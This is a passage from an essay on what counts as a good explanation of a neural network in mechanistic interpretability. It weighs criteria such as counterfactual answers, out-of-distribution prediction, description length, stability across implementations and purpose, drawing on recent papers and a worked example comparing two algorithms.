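Ayonrinde and Jaburi use zero-knowledge proofs to show that good grounds for believing something may not help anyone understand it. In cryptography, these proofs convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing about why. Similarly, a person who has checked a trace may understand little more than before, even though nothing in the trace is hidden.

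Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, score the trace on a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. It does well on accuracy, precision and consistency. It does badly on the three virtues they consider most important: simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to vary. (We could change one of the weights slightly and the network would usually perform just as well.)

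The trace also scores badly on co-explanation, which measures how much better an account predicts several observations together than one at a time:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E) \times \cdots \times P(x_n \mid E)}.$$

Here $E$ is the explanation and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the observations, such as a network's answers to $n$ inputs. A set of separate traces gives every answer a probability of 1, so it scores $\log 1 = 0$, as it should. But the correct algorithm also gives every answer a probability of 1, so it scores 0 too. The formula therefore can't distinguish an algorithm that unites the answers from a set of separate traces, and we need another criterion.

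### Answers to what-if questions

On Woodward's criterion, as Geiger and colleagues put it, we explain an outcome by identifying what made a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and making it possible in principle to control the outcome. A trace of a single run does badly, because we can't use it to work out what the network would have answered if the fourth object had been 1. If we add the network's weights, anyone with a computer can rerun the computation on any input, or after changing any unit, and answer every what-if question about the network. By Woodward's measure, a complete copy of a network would then be the best possible explanation of it. Few people would accept this for a language model with billions of weights. We could count only the questions a person can answer unaided, but then explanatory force depends partly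 on what people can grasp, and we need an account of that too.

The criterion also allows the contrived mappings that fit any algorithm to any network, as Geiger and colleagues accept. They doubt we could ask for more when explaining one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time. Usually, though, we have seen only a small sample of what a system does and want to predict what it will do next.

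### Prediction on new inputs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's algorithm helps with this. They gave Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct. One task was to say whether an item's price lay between two limits, and another was to work out who received something in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the variables of an algorithm for each task. Then they altered something that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign. The model's accuracy on prices fell from 96 to 91 per cent.

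Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like an interchange intervention. To predict whether the model will be right about a price in lira, they run the model on that price, copy the value of a located variable, and insert it into several runs on ordinary prices that the model got right. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly in the new format, so they predict a correct answer.

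They compared this with the model's confidence in its answers and with probes trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Method | Prices, original | Prices, new currency | Names, original | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
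| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe at the located variables | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

In Huang and colleagues' tests on the original prices, both probes did better than counterfactual simulation, so those results alone gave no reason to prefer the method based on the algorithm. After the change of currency, the probe at the end of the prompt was not much better than guessing. The probe at the located variables also lost most of its advantage, although it read the right part of the network. The best predictions then came from testing whether the variables still played their role in the algorithm, so knowing where they were was not enough on this task.

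Huang and colleagues altered each of the five tasks in two ways, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered versions. It improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. It did less well when the model mainly had to remember facts, or when researchers knew only a rough outline of the algorithm. On the original versions of multiple-choice questions in subjects from international law to abstract algebra, the model's confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). Confidence also scored higher on an instruction-following task when the researchers lengthened the prompts (0.931 against 0.860).

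Some locations in early layers also did well on the usual interchange test, with high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. This is probably because the model easily computes the values at those locations even when it later makes a mistake. Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers might prefer the better predictor when two locations have similar IIA.

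The model's confidence predicted fairly well on several tasks but, like a barometer, it explained nothing about how the system works, such as how the model compares prices. Prediction works better as a test of a proposed explanation than as a definition of one. It reveals mappings that have only memorised their examples, such as the non-linear map that failed on sentences with new names.

### Shorter descriptions

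A copy of a network can be used to answer what-if questions and predict new outputs, but it isn't simple. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three ways to measure simplicity: the number of things an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it.

Whether we count active features or bits makes a practical difference. People who train sparse autoencoders usually want few features to be active at once. That count doesn't penalize splitting one feature into several, or using a dictionary of a million features instead of a thousand. Counting bits does penalize a larger dictionary, because it takes about 10 bits to pick out one feature from a thousand and about 20 to pick out one from a million. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits avoids unwanted splitting.

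Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, base their account of a good explanation on such a count. It comes from a principle in statistics called minimum description length. The total cost of describing a network $N$ with the help of an explanation $E$ is

$$L(E) + L(N \mid E),$$

where $L(E)$ is the number of bits needed to state the explanation and $L(N \mid E)$ is the number needed to correct it until it reproduces what the network does. A copy of the network needs no corrections but is enormous. "It is some function or other" is short but leaves everything to the corrections. Gauderis and colleagues don't simply minimise the total. They look for the shortest explanation whose errors stay within a limit that the user chooses.

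This is closely related to being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would increase its log accuracy minus its complexity. If we measure both in bits, that quantity is the negative of the total above. An explanation is therefore hard to vary if no small change would reduce the total number of bits needed to state it and correct its mistakes.

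Gauderis and colleagues work through a small example, a network that names an animal and its colour from 64 input features. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each block or wire in the diagram:

- As a single block with $4 \times 64$ weights, the network takes 2,096 bits to describe.
- As three blocks, with the colour block also reading numbers that the animal block uses, it takes 1,824 bits.
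- Without that extra connection, it takes 1,744 bits.

The shortest of these descriptions is also the easiest to understand, because it separates the two jobs. But we can shorten it further. In the third version, one block turns 32 of the features into four numbers, and another turns those into scores for two animals. Because the network only multiplies and adds, we can combine the two blocks into one with $2 \times 32$ weights. By the same count, the description now takes 1,136 bits. The outputs are the same, but the description no longer includes the four intermediate numbers, even if the original network computes them. So the shortest description of a network's behavior can leave out a step in its computation.

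To prevent this, an explanation must match the network's intermediate values as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness, as opposed to behavioural faithfulness, which concerns only outputs. The trace is perfectly faithful in both senses, so we still need brevity to exclude it.

Short descriptions can also be hard to understand, as compressed files usually are. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count both the length of a description and the effort of connecting its parts to concepts that people have. A shorter description gives a better explanation only if the reduction in length is at least as large as any increase in this effort. The effort varies from person to person, and nobody has a general way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving shorter codes to the kinds of structure that people are likely to find intelligible, such as those with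 few connections. This works only if they guess those kinds correctly, and the paper contains no experiments that would test it.

Compact proofs offer a way to measure an explanation's simplicity without asking people what they understand. Researchers turn the explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level, then measure how much computation it takes to check the proof. Running the network on every input would give its exact accuracy, but even a network that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 1 to 64 has about 16.8 million possible inputs. A good explanation lets the proof cover many inputs in one step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this approach promising, although nobody yet knows how to get informative results for much larger models.

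### Stability across implementations

Two networks can have different weights and still follow the same algorithm. An account that applies to both leaves out details that make no difference to the behaviour, much as Ross's canonical model leaves out the ion channels of particular cells. This is a reason to prefer explanations that hold across implementations. The trace fails because it applies to only one set of weights, and accounts that depend on particular attention heads fail for the same reason.

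Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter to the behaviour, then check whether a network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variants than to that of the other network, after allowing for linear transformations. The score is 0 if its own variants are always more similar, and 1 if they are more similar only half the time. A score of 1 means the two networks probably share an interpretation.

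They first tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers gave little indication of which algorithm they used. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored highly. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the scores also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

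Sun and Toneva then compared how language models work out who received something. Earlier researchers had found that Pythia models of different sizes use one circuit for this and GPT-2 models another. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why.

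The main difficulty with stability is that an explanation can be stable because it contains very little information. "The network turns each input into the right output" is true of every network that does the task. Sun and Toneva measure this using interpretive compression, the distance between the two most different implementations of an interpretation. It is zero if we treat a circuit as its own interpretation and allow only one way of matching them, because the only implementation is then the circuit itself. It is as large as possible if we treat the whole network as a single box. We want a value in between, but the measure doesn't determine which one.

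Stability also matters more for some questions than for others. An algorithm that only one network uses is a poor explanation of how networks in general check a list for duplicates. But when a particular network makes a mistake, the reason may well be something peculiar to it.

### Usefulness for a purpose

Perhaps no single balance between detail and brevity is right, because people want explanations for different purposes. Williams and colleagues hold this view, known as explanatory pluralism, and would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a rough account may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing that it is safe requires a much more precise one. Gauderis and colleagues leave the user to set the limit on errors, and on this view the user's purpose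 determines that limit.

By this criterion, the trace is a bad explanation for most purposes, but an engineer who suspects that a chip has made an arithmetic error may need that list of multiplications.

However, some useful things explain nothing, such as a car's heat gauge, or a direction that researchers can use to control a network even though the network doesn't normally use it. We could exclude these cases by requiring the purpose to be understanding how the system works, but that relies on the idea of explanation we wanted to define. A stated purpose can help us choose between explanations and decide how much detail to include, but it can't turn a description into an explanation.

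### Does explanatory force come from the world or from understanding?

These criteria partly reflect a disagreement about what an explanation is. On ontic accounts, a model explains to the extent that it correctly represents dependencies in the world, and Kaplan and Craver argue for the 3M requirement on this basis. On epistemic accounts, a model explains by helping people understand, as Gervais argues for dynamical models.

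Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the contrast slightly differently, between ontic explanations, which refer to real entities, and epistemic ones, which may use idealisations that correspond to nothing real. They take the word "ontic" from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, and they require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be ontic. One of their examples of an explanation that isn't ontic is about networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later learn a general rule. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and others proposed that this happens because the circuit for the general rule is more efficient than the one for memorising. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that efficiency is a hypothesised measure, but it could still be a real property of a circuit.

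Both epistemic and ontic accounts can reject the trace as an explanation, though it seems at first to favour epistemic ones, since every dependency in it is real and it lacks only intelligibility. On an ontic view, most of the trace is irrelevant to why the network answered no instead of yes. Any positive output would have meant no, so it doesn't matter that the output was exactly 0.01. An explanation that includes only what made a difference will be much shorter than the trace, whether or not anyone reads it.

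Epistemic accounts have the opposite problem with Ptolemy's model, which gave many astronomers a feeling of understanding. To exclude the model, these accounts must also require an explanation to be accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine the two ideas, saying that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it.

Once each side has made these additions, they disagree mainly about explanations that nobody can grasp. Suppose a network relies on concepts that no human could learn. Its behaviour would still have an explanation on an ontic account, but on an epistemic account it would have none, at least for us. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant, but they offer this as a conjecture and don't argue for it.

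### When the criteria conflict

Geiger and colleagues consider a network that nearly, but not perfectly, follows the algorithm for the same-or-different task. A more complicated algorithm fits the network exactly, but they suggest the simpler one may still explain more.

In an invented example, researchers test a network on 1,000 sets of pictures. Algorithm A compares each pair and then compares the results, and it matches the network's answers on 990 sets. Algorithm B adds a complicated rule about shading and matches all 1,000. On 1,000 new sets, A matches 985 answers and B only 960.

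Description length favours A if the rule about shading is long enough. It takes about 10 bits to pick out one set from 1,000, so we can correct A's ten mistakes with about 100 bits. If it takes 150 bits to state the extra rule, B costs more than it saves. But if the user insists on a perfect fit, as Gauderis and colleagues allow, A isn't acceptable without its list of corrections. The other criteria also give different verdicts:

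| Criterion or account | Which algorithm to choose |
|---|---|
| What-if questions | B for the tested sets, A for new ones |
| Prediction | A |
| Description length | A, unless the user requires a perfect fit |
| Stability | A, if similar networks follow it but make different mistakes |
| Purpose | B to reproduce the test results, A to anticipate new answers |
| Ontic account | Whichever better matches the dependencies inside the network |
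| Epistemic account | A, if its errors don't mislead people about how the network works |

The ontic account is the only one here that requires looking inside the network. Suppose researchers find a unit that responds to shading, and the network stops making the ten mistakes when they disable it. B would then be right that shading matters, even if its rule was wrong about how. The best explanation would be A plus a better account of what that unit does. If they find no such unit, B's poor predictions suggest that its extra rule fitted the original sets by accident.

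Geiger and colleagues give another reason why A might explain more. If the network belongs to a larger system that treats the ten answers as errors and tends to correct them, A describes what the network is moving towards. We could then say that the network misrepresented those pictures, whereas under B its answers are exactly what the algorithm required. However, A wouldn't explain why the network made those ten mistakes.
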